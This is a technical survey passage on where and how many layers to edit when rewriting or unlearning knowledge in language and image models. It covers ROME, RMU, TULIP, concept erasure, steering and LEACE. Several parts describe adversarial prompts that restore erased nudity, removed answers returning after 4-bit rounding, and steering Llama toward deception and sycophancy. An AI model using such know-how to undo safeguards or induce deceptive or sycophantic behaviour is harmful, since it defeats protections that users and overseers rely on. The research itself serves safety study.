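Multiple-choice accuracy can also understate the damage. Setting two super weights to zero in OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can often rank four given answers even when it can no longer write coherent text. An editor therefore needs to measure perplexity, accuracy on several kinds of task and the quality of generated text.

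### Collapse after a single ROME edit

An edit can cause this kind of damage without deleting anything. Yang, Sun and colleagues showed in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) that a single ROME edit can ruin a model's performance on unrelated tasks. Later work traced most of the problem to how the original ROME code computed the edit.

Written out in full, ROME's formula divides by a number that depends on the subject's key $k_*$:

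$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

With the same key throughout, the denominator is always positive. But the program used both the average key over several random prefixes, $\bar{k}$, and the key from the prompt without a prefix, $k_0$. The denominator was therefore $(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}k_0$, which can be close to zero if the two keys are very different. If it falls from 1 to 0.01, the change to the weights becomes 100 times larger.

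Yang, Sun and colleagues explain in *The Fall of ROME* (2024) why this affected only some facts. In most of the cases that collapsed, the subject was the first token of the prompt, and its key there was very different from its key after a prefix. This fits the evidence that massive activations make the first token's representation unlike that of any ordinary word, though other effects of being first could contribute.

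*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) introduced R-ROME, which uses the averaged key everywhere and avoids these sudden collapses. Datta and colleagues used R-ROME to find golden layers. Even with consistent keys, the edited fact may fail to appear when the subject opens the prompt. Yang, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by also adding a prefix when they used the edited model.

### Norm growth over many edits

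Damage accumulates over successive edits, even when each edit does little harm alone. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT edits one after another. The models slowly lost earlier edits and general abilities, and then collapsed abruptly.

One cause of this damage is growth in the norm, or overall size, of the edited matrix. Suppose the change from each edit has a norm equal to 2% of the original matrix's norm. If every change points in the same direction as the original matrix, 50 edits double the norm. If the changes are at right angles to the original matrix and to each other, 50 edits raise the norm by only 1%, but 2,500 edits still raise it by 41%.

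When editing increases the norm of an MLP's weight matrix, the MLP adds larger vectors to the residual stream. After normalisation, the outputs of other components make up a smaller share of the stream, so unedited layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025) found that ROME-style methods partly depend on this growth in the norm, because it gives the edited layers more influence over the output. Its method, ENCORE, limits the norm and stops fitting each new fact once the model has learned it well enough. With these limits, the models kept their performance on other tasks through 10,000 edits.

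### Keeping an edit away from existing keys

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEdit* (2024), restricts the direction of the change instead of its size. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of knowledge that the edit should preserve. AlphaEdit multiplies the change $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ chosen so that $PK_0 = 0$. Then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the edited MLP gives the same output as before for every one of those keys. Researchers call this a null-space constraint, because the change can only use directions in which the preserved keys have no component. ROME, by contrast, only limits the disturbance to existing keys.

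In a real model, the preserved keys usually have at least a small component in every direction. AlphaEdit therefore restricts its edits to the directions in which those components are smallest, so the protection is approximate. The protection also covers only the kinds of text used to collect $K_0$. If that text contains no mathematics, the constraint may not protect the keys used in mathematical reasoning. A fact whose key closely resembles the preserved ones is hard to edit, because the projection removes most of the change.

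### Checks before and after an edit

Yu and colleagues can locate super weights with one prompt and no training data. They run the prompt and plot the largest input and output of each MLP's last matrix $W$. Suppose one layer has a spike at input $k$ and another at output $j$. If the product of the input spike and one weight accounts for most of the output,

$$Y_j \approx X_k W_{jk}$$

then $W_{jk}$ is the super weight. They set it to zero, run the prompt again to look for others, and repeat until the spikes are small. One prompt may be enough for the main ones. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found that nine positions caused the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts they tried.

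An editor can then exclude these weights from the update, or choose a layer without them. This matters most for methods that train early layers, such as unlearning at layer 2. Excluding the weights isn't enough, because an edit to an earlier layer can change the input that triggers the spike. Massive activations are nearly constant in an intact model, so comparing their size, dimension and starting layer before and after the edit should reveal such a change.

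It also helps to disable each candidate layer temporarily and measure perplexity, factual recall and multi-step mathematics. A large drop in performance shows which abilities to test after the edit, but it doesn't rule the layer out, since an edit changes much less than a deletion. For ROME-style edits, the editor should record the norm of each change relative to that of the matrix. A sudden jump suggests that the denominator in the update formula is close to zero, while a steady rise over many edits is an early sign of norm growth.

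## How the depth of an edit trades removal against damage

Changing the first layers can harm everything that later layers compute from their outputs. Changing only the last few layers does not alter the earlier layers that retrieve the unwanted knowledge. Many unlearning methods therefore change layers in between. The best depth also depends on where a method measures its loss, because a loss at a late layer can train the weights of an early one.

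### RMU and the length of its target

RMU is convenient for testing the effect of depth because changing its loss layer moves the edit up or down the network. At that layer, RMU trains activations on forget text towards a fixed target $c\,u$, where $u$ is a random unit vector, while a retain term keeps activations on retain text close to their original values. Standard RMU updates the loss layer and the two layers before it.

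According to *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), RMU's designers chose the layer by hyperparameter search, which means trying several settings and keeping the one with the best scores.

The target's length, $c$, has to suit the layer because the residual stream usually gets longer with depth, as every layer adds to it. Suppose $c$ is 20, and ordinary activations have length 10 at layer 7 and 100 at layer 25. When training has moved an activation at layer 7 halfway to the target, what remains of the original has length 5 and the part along $u$ has length 10. At layer 25, what remains has length 50, five times the part along $u$, so later layers can still use most of the original.

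Adaptive RMU, a later version, makes the target proportional to the length of each activation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\big\|h - \beta\,\|h_{\text{frozen}}\|\,u\big\|^2$$

Kim and colleagues credit this change with making RMU effective at later layers too, but an editor still has to search for the best layer.

### The same edit at five depths

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), who did not design RMU, tried to make unlearning in a few languages carry over to others. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on exam questions in several languages. The forget set was high-school chemistry, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and the retain set was history and law. They then ran RMU on only English, Spanish and Portuguese text, updating one layer instead of three. The figures are accuracy in percent,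 and the averages cover those three languages plus German, French, Hindi and Italian.

| Edited layer | Chemistry, English | Chemistry, average | History and law, English | History and law, German | History and law, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 74.9 | 84 | 58 | 59.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 63 | 1 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.1 | 75 | 35 | 44.6 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.3 | 77 | 49 | 54.7 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.0 | 79 | 56 | 57.3 |
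| 30 | 86 | 74.0 | 84 | 58 | 59.1 |

The edit at layer 2 removed the chemistry answers in all seven languages. It also removed most of the history and law answers in the four languages outside the training text, where accuracy fell to 10% in French and to 0–1% in the other three. Accuracy in English, Spanish and Portuguese fell by about 21 to 23 percentage points each. Li and colleagues conclude that shallow layers hold basic representations that the model uses for every language. The retain term seems to have protected those representations only in the languages it covered.

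The edit at layer 30 removed nothing, probably because one late layer could not push the activations far enough, at least with these training settings. If training had moved the activations at layer 30 to a random vector, the few remaining layers could hardly have kept giving the right answers. Accuracy on history and law also stayed the same to the percentage point in every language. The team explains the result by saying that earlier layers have already retrieved the knowledge, and that the last layers mostly turn it into words of a particular language. That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it.

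The edited model's chemistry scores of 0–2% may mean that it no longer gives a recognisable answer to anything that looks like chemistry, which RMU can cause without removing the facts. Guessing on a four-option exam gives about 25%, yet before fine-tuning Llama scored only 12% on the English chemistry questions and 5% on history and law. A higher score therefore seems to require a form of answer that the model learned in fine-tuning.

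### Choosing a middle region by comparing languages

The team's method, MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure), looks for layers where a sentence and its translations have similar activations. It gives each layer two scores. Alignment is the average CKA between pairs of languages. The other score, LRDS, measures how much more alike texts are when they share a language, so a value near zero means that the layer groups texts by meaning. MUTE keeps the layers that do well on both:

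$$\Lambda = \{\,l : \text{Align}_l \ge \text{mean}(\text{Align})\ \text{ and }\ \text{LRDS}_l \le \alpha \cdot \min(\text{LRDS})\,\}$$

This $\alpha$ is a tolerance, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in RMU. In Llama-3.1-8B, a tolerance of 2.5 gives layers 8 to 23. For RMU, MUTE then picks layer 9, the earliest layer where alignment is near its maximum, so that the disturbance passes through as many later layers as possible.

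Layer 9 was a good choice, but layer 16 did better on both removal and average retention. Damage declined gradually from layer 2 to layer 16, with no sudden improvement at the edge of the region. RMU's results don't show where the region's upper edge is, because the team tried no layer between 16 and 30. The tolerance ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 across models, which leaves a lot of freedom in deciding where the region ends.

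The choice of training languages mattered little. When the edit was trained on German, French and Italian instead, average chemistry accuracy was again about 1% and retained accuracy was 54.0%.

The evidence from other models is weaker. In Qwen-2.5-7B, MUTE selected layer 19, where chemistry accuracy fell to 15.8%, compared with 33.7% after an edit at layer 23. In BLOOM-7b1, it selected layer 5 of 30 and removed the chemistry completely. However, retained accuracy in BLOOM was 6.0% after a shallow edit, 6.4% at the selected layer and 7.9% after a deep edit. These scores are too low and too close together to show that the selected layer protected anything. The three selected layers are also at very different relative depths, so an editor can't assume that Llama's, a bit above a quarter of the way up, will work in other models.

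Li and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the edits had removed the knowledge from inside the model. After edits at layers 9 and 16, the average probability of the correct chemistry answer at intermediate layers fell to 1.50% in English, while the figure for retained subjects barely changed. After the edit at layer 30, the chemistry figure stayed at 29.4%. But an edit at layer 30 can't alter anything at the layers below it, so that result was largely predictable. RMU also replaces activations with a random vector, so the lens would show no answer beyond the edited layer even if the layers below still retrieved it.

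SimNPO, by comparison, trains a model to give the forgotten answers a lower probability and measures its loss at the output. With SimNPO updating one layer at a time, edits in the shallow layers left average chemistry accuracy at 0.7%, as with RMU, but accuracy on history and law was 55.3% instead of RMU's 21.9%. After an edit at layer 9, accuracy on history and law was 58.6%, almost the same as before the edit. The harm at layer 2 therefore came from RMU forcing that layer's activations towards a random vector, rather than from changing the weights of a shallow layer. SimNPO's loss allows any change in the early weights that alters the final answer.

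### Where an answer forms

MUTE uses one depth for a whole forget set. Kim and colleagues tested whether every answer becomes fixed at the same depth. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs on 200 invented authors. They trained the target model on the full set and the oracle on all but the 5% to be forgotten, so the oracle behaves as a perfectly unlearned model should.

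Both models received a question from the forgotten part, followed by the correct answer up to some token, and had to predict the next token. The oracle predicted 61% of tokens correctly, presumably because many follow from grammar or from the question. The team then ran the oracle again, but replaced its residual stream at the last position of one layer with the target model's before running the oracle's remaining layers, which raised accuracy to 100%.

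The oracle never saw these facts, so the information must have come from the grafted vector. Kim and colleagues therefore divide the computation into formation, where the model works out the next token and writes it into the residual stream, and readout, where the remaining layers turn that stream into token scores. Since the oracle can do the readout without knowing the facts, they argue that unlearning should disrupt formation and leave readout alone.

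A graft at the last layer would succeed almost automatically, since only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after it. The informative part is how early grafts start to work. The team defines the formation–readout boundary for a context $x$ with correct next token $t$ as

$$\ell^{*}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell : \arg\max_{v}\big[\tilde{M}_{k+1:L}(h_k(x))\big]_v = t \ \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\Big\}$$

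where $h_k(x)$ is the target model's stream at layer $k$ and $\tilde{M}_{k+1:L}$ is the rest of the oracle. Suppose a graft works at layer 14, fails from 15 to 17 and works at every layer from 18 on. The boundary is then 18, because the early success was probably noise. Boundaries varied widely between tokens, so any fixed layer comes too early for some and too late for others.

No oracle is available in practice, because unlearning is meant to avoid training one. TULIP therefore uses the logit lens to estimate the boundary as the earliest layer from which the correct token remains the top prediction. The tuned lens was worse at separating layers before the true boundary from those after it. Kim and colleagues suspect that its extra training lets it predict the token before the model has finished forming it.

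At the estimated boundary, TULIP penalises the squared cosine similarity between the normalised stream and the correct token's row of the output matrix, $w_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\langle \phi(h_{\hat\ell}(x)),\, w_t\rangle}{\|\phi(h_{\hat\ell}(x))\|\,\|w_t\|}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the final normalisation. The loss layer differs from token to token, and training updates all the layers up to it. A layer that forms one token may read out another, so a second term keeps the activations on retain text close to their old values at every layer.

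### Fixed layers, offsets and borrowed losses

The removal score on TOFU is the p-value of a test that compares the edited model with the oracle. A high value means the test didn't detect a difference between them, which doesn't prove they are the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP scored 0.89 on average and RMU 0.14, and both kept a usefulness score of 0.94. When asked about a geology author born in Karachi, one edited model gave the same wrong name as the oracle.

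Kim and colleagues then applied TULIP's loss at a single layer for all tokens, and repeated this for layers across the network. The model's usefulness hardly changed across most choices of layer. Removal was best near the second-to-last layer, though still worse than when each token had its own layer. A late edit did nothing in the MUTE experiment, but the two experiments updated different layers. A late loss in TULIP trains nearly the whole network, while the MUTE experiment allowed changes only in layer 30.

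They also shifted the loss a fixed number of layers before or after each token's estimated boundary, and removal worked best with no shift. If the loss comes too early, later layers can still form the token. If it comes too late, training also changes readout layers needed for other text, which conflicts with the retain term. Both experiments used a single training run.

Four older methods improved when they used TULIP's layers with their own losses:

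| Method | Usefulness, original layer | Usefulness, TULIP's layers | Removal, original layer | Removal, TULIP's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |

GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO normally measure their loss at the output and train every layer, so they gained mainly in usefulness. RMU already preserved usefulness and gained in removal. TULIP scored 0.997 for removal in the same run, so much of its advantage comes from its loss function rather than the choice of layer.

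TULIP's advantage is also less consistent elsewhere. On Llama-3.2-3B, with 5% of the data to forget, TULIP scored 0.42 and RMU 0.39. With 10%, TULIP scored 0.16 and LUNAR, which redirects activations towards refusals at one fixed layer, scored 0.37. TULIP lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0% on WMDP's biology questions and from 58.9% to 52.8% on MMLU. RMU did worse on both, with 45.2% and 51.2%, but the *EvoMU* paper reports much better RMU results on the same model, 31.2% and 57.1%. Kim and colleagues may have compared TULIP with a poorly tuned version of RMU.

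TULIP's removal mostly survived rewording of the questions, with a score of 0.81. Rounding the edited weights to 4 bits lowered the score to 0.30, below LUNAR's 0.45. Small changes to the weights can disappear in rounding, so the old answer may return.

### Why one layer can be enough for rewriting a fact

Datta and colleagues found that rewriting facts at one "golden layer" works nearly as well as rewriting each fact at its own best layer. Several differences between the tasks could explain why TULIP's results differ.

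An edit that rewrites a fact can succeed by making the new answer outweigh the old one, but an edit that removes a fact adds no new answer. If a removal edit is made at a layer before the old answer has finished forming, later layers may complete it.

The golden-layer experiments also edited one fact at a time, restarting from the original model each time. Unlearning changes the same weights for every item in the forget set, so an update that suits one item can disturb the readout of another. Editing a single layer might work better if the model had to forget only one fact.

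The need for separate layers comes partly from TULIP's loss, which removes the stream's alignment with the correct token's output vector. Before the boundary, there may be little alignment to remove. A loss that doesn't depend on output vectors should be less sensitive to the exact layer. RMU uses no output vectors and still gained from TULIP's layers, so the loss can't be the whole explanation, but RMU's gain was measured in only one run.

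The measures of success also differ. Rewrite accuracy measures only whether the new answer appears, while the TOFU score compares the edited model with one that never saw the data. Datta and colleagues might have found larger differences between layers if they had tested for traces of the old fact.

### Editing the bottom layers anyway

Localisation sometimes points to layers that are risky to edit. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, ran into this when they adapted fact editing to unlearning. Their method sends a sensitive prompt to a neutral output, such as the token that ends a text, and also removes the old output. If the columns of $M_f$ are the MLP outputs for the facts to forget, the method multiplies the MLP's last matrix $W$ by a matrix $D$ chosen so that

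$$M_f^{\top} D = 0, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad M_f^{\top}(DW)k = 0 \ \text{ for every key } k$$

The edited MLP can then no longer write anything in the directions of the old outputs, whatever the input. This guarantee is stronger than ROME's, but other layers can still write in those directions.

Lin and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts to choose the layers. At the subject's last token, the position usually used to choose layers for fact editing, the MLPs' effect often peaked in the bottom layers. Editing those layers badly damaged the models' general abilities, though they give no figures for these edits. For Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, they therefore edited layers in the middle of the network, where the effect peaked at the prompt's last token. The edit still uses keys from the subject's last token, so the new layers are a practical compromise, not a better estimate of where the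 facts are.

The compromise worked reasonably well. A large-batch variant of the method removed 1,000 CounterFact-style facts from Llama-3.2-3B. The average probability of the old answer fell from 22.1% to 0%, and from 19.6% to 5.1% for reworded prompts. Perplexity rose only from 12.88 to 13.05, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% to 12.4%. On a second dataset, ZsRE, the probability of the old answer fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%.

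Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, kept to the layers that tracing had chosen. They took part in a competition to remove invented documents and personal details from two OLMo models. Tracing on 125 questions about details such as social security numbers pointed to layers 0 to 5. They froze everything above and trained those six layers to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set:

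$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.3 \times 6^{\Delta} + 0.8$$

Here $\Delta$ is the rise in retain loss since the start, and the program keeps $\alpha$ within fixed limits. The constraint tightens as the damage grows, since $\alpha$ would be 1.1 with no rise and 2.6 with a rise of 1.

They compared several choices of which weights to edit in the 7B model after eight passes through the public data. The middle columns give the model's accuracy after the edit on questions about each set. MMLU accuracy was 0.51 before the edit.

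| Weights trained | Forget set | Retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.00 | 0.341 | 0.391 |
| Layers 0–5, attention and MLP | 0.147 | 0.946 | 0.410 |
| Layers 0–5, MLP only | 0.292 | 0.839 | 0.477 |
| Layers 0–5, attention only | 0.614 | 0.958 | 0.472 |

Restricting the edit to the early layers preserved the retain set very well, but the MMLU score, a measure of general knowledge, fell almost as far as it did after training the whole model. Training only the MLPs preserved the MMLU score but left twice as much of the forget set in the model. The retain term protected the subjects it contained, just as RMU's retain term had protected English, Spanish and Portuguese, but not German, when the edit was at layer 2.

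The final competition run used about twice as much data, and MMLU accuracy in the 7B model fell to 0.275, close to guessing. Agrawal and Huang attribute this to overfitting and suggest that larger models need fewer update steps. They also report that the 1B model kept 88% of its MMLU accuracy, which went from 0.27 to 0.24. But the model was already close to guessing before the edit, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

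The OLMo results therefore support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that editing the bottom layers can reduce general ability. They also show that an editor can protect chosen material while changing those layers. Agrawal and Huang did not try editing a block of middle layers, so their comparison doesn't show that layers 0 to 5 were the best place to remove this material.

### An early update with a late loss

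Image generators give the clearest test of separating the loss layer from the update layer. In many of them, a transformer called the text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a second network, the denoiser, uses these to generate the image. Earlier causal tracing of the CLIP text encoder used in Stable Diffusion found that visual attributes such as style depend on its first layer, so a method called Diff-QuickFix edits only that layer.

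*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) found that this worked less well for nudity. The share of images with nudity fell from 24.8% to 7.1%, but images of ordinary scenes matched their prompts less closely. An RMU-style loss at the first layer cut that share to 0.75% but ruined the images of ordinary scenes.

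Their own method, HiRM, still updates only the first layer but computes its loss at the last layer. It pushes the encoder's late activations for the unwanted concept towards a random vector or a broader concept, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". To test this choice, Lee and colleagues kept the update in the first layer and computed the loss at different encoder layers, which are numbered 0 to 11. The match score measures how well images fit their prompts, and the last column measures how much ordinary images changed.

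| Where the loss applies | Images with nudity | Match with prompt | Change in other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.8% | 31.0 | – |
| Layer 0, MLP | 0.8% | 18.7 | 0.60 |
| Layer 1, MLP | 0.3% | 18.7 | 0.45 |
| Layer 3, attention | 3.8% | 27.5 | 0.34 |
| Layer 9, attention | 4.4% | 30.1 | 0.26 |
| Layer 11, attention | 2.5% | 30.1 | 0.24 |
| Layer 11, MLP | 13.1% | 30.0 | 0.25 |

The same weights changed in every row, so the differences in damage come from the position of the loss. RMU and SimNPO showed the same pattern in Llama's shallow layers. An early loss determines what the first layer must output, and many concepts share that output. A late loss lets training find a smaller change that only has to take effect by the end. HiRM did this without a retain set. The loss's position within a layer also matters, since nudity was five times as common with the loss on the last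 MLP as on the attention part of the same layer.

For painting styles, the late loss brought no clear benefit. Diff-QuickFix made 96.4% of the target styles unrecognisable and kept 93.9% of the others. The better version of HiRM scored 96.2% and 92.7%. Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is more abstract than a style and emerges from several cues in the prompt, which the encoder combines only in its later layers.

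An edit to the text encoder also leaves the denoiser able to draw the concept. Prompts that an attacker had optimised against the edited model still produced nudity in 19–23% of cases, compared with 78% for the original. Putting the edited encoder into Flux, a newer generator that also uses a second text encoder, reduced nudity only from 88% to 38% on one set of adversarial prompts. Editing Flux's denoiser with an older method, ESD, gave 41%, and combining the two edits gave 13%, so each edit seems to prevent some nudity that the other allows.

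### Diffusion transformers and shared weights

In newer image generators, the denoiser is a transformer, so an editor can choose among its layers too. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) score each layer by how much the words for a concept add to the image through attention. For each part of the image, they add up the vectors that a word's token contributes across all attention heads and take the length of the sum. They then average these lengths over the image and many prompts.

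To check the scores, they gave the top-ranked layers a neutral prompt, such as "a character" instead of "the Batman", and gave all the other layers the original. In PixArt-α, which has 28 layers, doing this at four layers removed the recognisable style of about 80% of artists. Picasso's style took six to eight layers and Van Gogh's about twelve. Knowledge was concentrated in a few layers in SANA and spread over more in PixArt-α. In FLUX, knowledge of animals was spread over more layers than knowledge of celebrities or copyrighted characters. An edit depth that works for one concept or generator may therefore leave much of the knowledge in place for another.

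Zarei and colleagues then fine-tuned only the five top-ranked layers of PixArt-α to remove each of 30 artists' styles. This erased the styles about as well as tuning the whole model, did less harm to other artists' styles and to image quality, and used about 30% less memory. They compared this method only with tuning the whole model, so the benefit may come as much from changing fewer layers as from changing the right ones.

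Single-stream image generators such as Z-Image put text and image tokens into one sequence, and every layer uses the same attention matrices for both, so training that suppresses a word also changes how the model processes every part of the picture. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Z-Erase* that fine-tuning these shared matrices with existing erasure methods consistently reduced the output to noise.

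Their remedy restricts the change by token instead of by depth. If $H$ contains the activations of all tokens and $S_T$ is a matrix that keeps the text tokens and sets the image tokens to zero, each attention matrix $W$ acts as

$$H' = HW + S_T H\,\Delta W$$

The change $\Delta W$ applies only to text tokens, while image tokens pass through the old weights. With this restriction the images no longer collapsed, but some of the older methods erased too little and another left severe artefacts. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, setting the image's attention to the unwanted word to zero. This removed the concept when the prompt spelled the word correctly, but the tower reappeared when "Eiffel" was misspelled as "Eiffle".

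## How many layers to edit

After finding a suitable depth, an editor still has to decide how many layers to change there. The four common choices fail in different ways.

| Layers edited | Reason for the choice | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| One | Takes little compute, is easy to check and leaves most of the model alone | Other layers still supply the concept or restore it |
| A block of neighbours | Neighbouring layers often share a function | Changes accumulate along the block and overshoot |
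| A scattered set | The highest-scoring layers are not always adjacent | A layer with a low score still holds part of the concept |
| Every layer | The editor doesn't have to locate anything | Unrelated abilities suffer, while the weights that hold the concept may barely change |

Editing one layer is often enough to rewrite a fact, and SLUG removed a celebrity from an image model by editing a single layer. For most removals, though, the evidence favours editing several layers.

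### Blocks of neighbouring layers

MEMIT, the method with which Meng and colleagues followed ROME, rewrites facts in a block of adjacent MLPs. It first finds a vector $z$ that makes the model give the new answer when the residual stream holds it after the block's last layer, $L$. It then edits the layers from the bottom up. At layer $l$, the MLP has to supply

$$\frac{z - h_L}{L - l + 1}$$

where $h_L$ is the stream at layer $L$ after the edits made so far. Suppose a block has four layers and the stream is 8 units short of $z$. The first layer aims to supply a quarter of that, or 2 units. If only 1 unit survives to layer $L$, the gap is 7, and the second layer aims for a third of it. The last layer supplies whatever is still missing.

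Dividing an edit across several layers keeps the change to each one small. Moving one layer by 8 units gives a squared change of 64, while moving four layers by 2 units each gives a total squared change of 16. But MEMIT gives each edited layer an equal share, regardless of how much that layer contributed to the old answer, so it is better suited to overriding a fact than to finding and removing every copy of it.

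In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) steered five consecutive layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because the effect of steering was spread over neighbouring layers, and no single layer had most of it. They tested each of the 32 layers in turn for three behaviours. At each layer, they added the difference between the average activations with and without a behaviour, then measured how far this changed the model's verdict on whether a transcript showed the behaviour. They chose the five consecutive layers with the highest total effect.

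| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Layers steered |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the behaviours, the window ends nine or ten layers before the layer with the best detection probe, so a block centred on that layer would have missed the window entirely.

The totals come from steering one layer at a time, so they don't show what five layers do together. At strength 1, each layer's vector is long enough to move the average activation from one class to the other, so steering five layers at once can overshoot. On mathematics questions, steering towards sycophancy at strength 1 raised a judge model's rating from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10. Coherence was 9.2 at strength 0.5, 4.2 at strength 1 and 1.0 at strength 2. For deception and high-stakes situations, the ratings moved by at most 1.4 points on data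 unlike the training examples, even where the model's verdicts on transcripts changed a lot. Bajwa and Poesio did not compare five layers with other numbers, so their study gives a reason to use a block of layers but doesn't show that five is the right size.

### Scattered sets

*Where Identity Lives* describes a method that trains the quarter of a model's MLP layers with the largest causal effect on answers about a person in a picture. The method never trains layers 0 and 1, which is sensible because disturbing the first layers can do a lot of damage. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, it selects layers 7–10, 13–15 and 18. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it selects a single block, layers 7–13, and in Qwen3-VL-8B it selects nine layers scattered between 8 and 22.

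A second test supports editing several layers. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA to teach it about invented people, then copied the fine-tuned MLP weights into the original model, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. The model's score on the right answers rose most as they added layers 8 to 15, so no single layer held the new knowledge.

They then compared sets of seven layers in Qwen2.5-VL, using the same unlearning loss each time. The figures are the percentage of correct answers.

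| Weights trained | People to forget | People to remember |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| MLPs with the largest causal effect | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| MLPs with a middling effect | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLPs with the smallest effect | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Random MLPs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Every layer, attention and MLP | 60.0 | 73.5 |

Training only the selected layers did better than training the whole network on both measures. Training the layers with the smallest effect, or random ones, broke the model. Oddly, training seven random MLPs did much more damage than training all the layers. One possible explanation is that those sets included layer 0 or 1. If so, part of the apparent benefit of causal ranking comes from leaving those two layers out. The results come from a single run.

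The complete method adds a second loss that preserves the model's answers about clothing, hair and background in the same pictures. This lowered accuracy on the people it was meant to forget from 50.0% to 36.0%, while accuracy on other people fell only from 76.8% to 74.9%.

A set of layers chosen for one kind of input can miss the layers that matter for another. In LLaVA, the MLPs had their largest effect at layers 7–12 when a picture identified the person, but at layers 0–5 when the question gave the person's name. The researchers therefore ran two edits, one for names and one for pictures.

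### Training every layer

Training all the layers changes some more than others. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning at seven depths. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, the change grew towards the output. The last layer accounted for 98% of the total change in GPT-2 and 41% in BERT-base.

When a whole network is trained, activations tend to change more towards the output. Some of this is unavoidable, because activations at the last layer also reflect every weight change below it. Later layers also tend to receive larger weight updates. When Billa forced every layer's weights to change by the same proportion, activations still changed more towards the output in 10 of 12 tests on BERT, OPT and GPT-2, but in only 3 of 8 on Pythia and CodeGen, one of them by a negligible amount. None of these tests trained a model to unlearn,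 so the pattern may differ for unlearning. Still, training the whole network may not change the middle layers much, and many facts seem to be stored there.

### Erasing a linear concept at one layer or at all of them

If a linear probe can read a concept, an editor can calculate the change instead of training the model. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for this with a mathematical guarantee. It proves that a linear classifier predicting the concept from activations can do no better than a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual ones.

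Many changes would make the averages equal. LEACE makes the one that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance. For a concept with two classes, the formula comes to

$$x' = x - d\,\frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the class averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together.

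Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, that have a correlation of 0.8, and the class averages differ only in the first number. Ordinary projection sets the first number to 0 for every text, which is an average squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second number, so (1.5, 1.0) becomes (0.8, 1.0). The first number now has the same average in both classes because the second does. The average squared change is only 0.36, because LEACE keeps the part of the first number that can be predicted from the second.

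The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose the activation along some direction is −3 or 3 when a concept is present and −1 or 1 when it is absent. Both averages are 0, so LEACE removes nothing, but a classifier that squares the activation separates the classes perfectly. A transformer's MLPs are also nonlinear, so after an erasure at layer 5, layer 6 could use this difference in magnitude to make the concept linearly predictable again. The guarantee also assumes that new texts have the same averages as the texts used to compute the formula.

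Concept scrubbing deals with this problem by applying LEACE at every layer in turn. Each erasure changes what the next layer receives, so the editor works from the first layer to the last, fitting each formula to the already altered activations. The *LEACE* paper used scrubbing to remove part-of-speech information from language models, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The damage to the models' predictions showed how much they relied on that information. The paper reports that LEACE's smaller changes preserved performance substantially better than other erasure methods that remove as much linear information. Scrubbing will still probably harm a model more than a single erasure, since it removes something at every layer and the changes accumulate.

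Billa applied LEACE to BERT-base one layer at a time, for three concepts. The test used pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. The table shows by what percentage the distance between them shrank after each erasure.

| Concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.2 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Sentiment | 2.6 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
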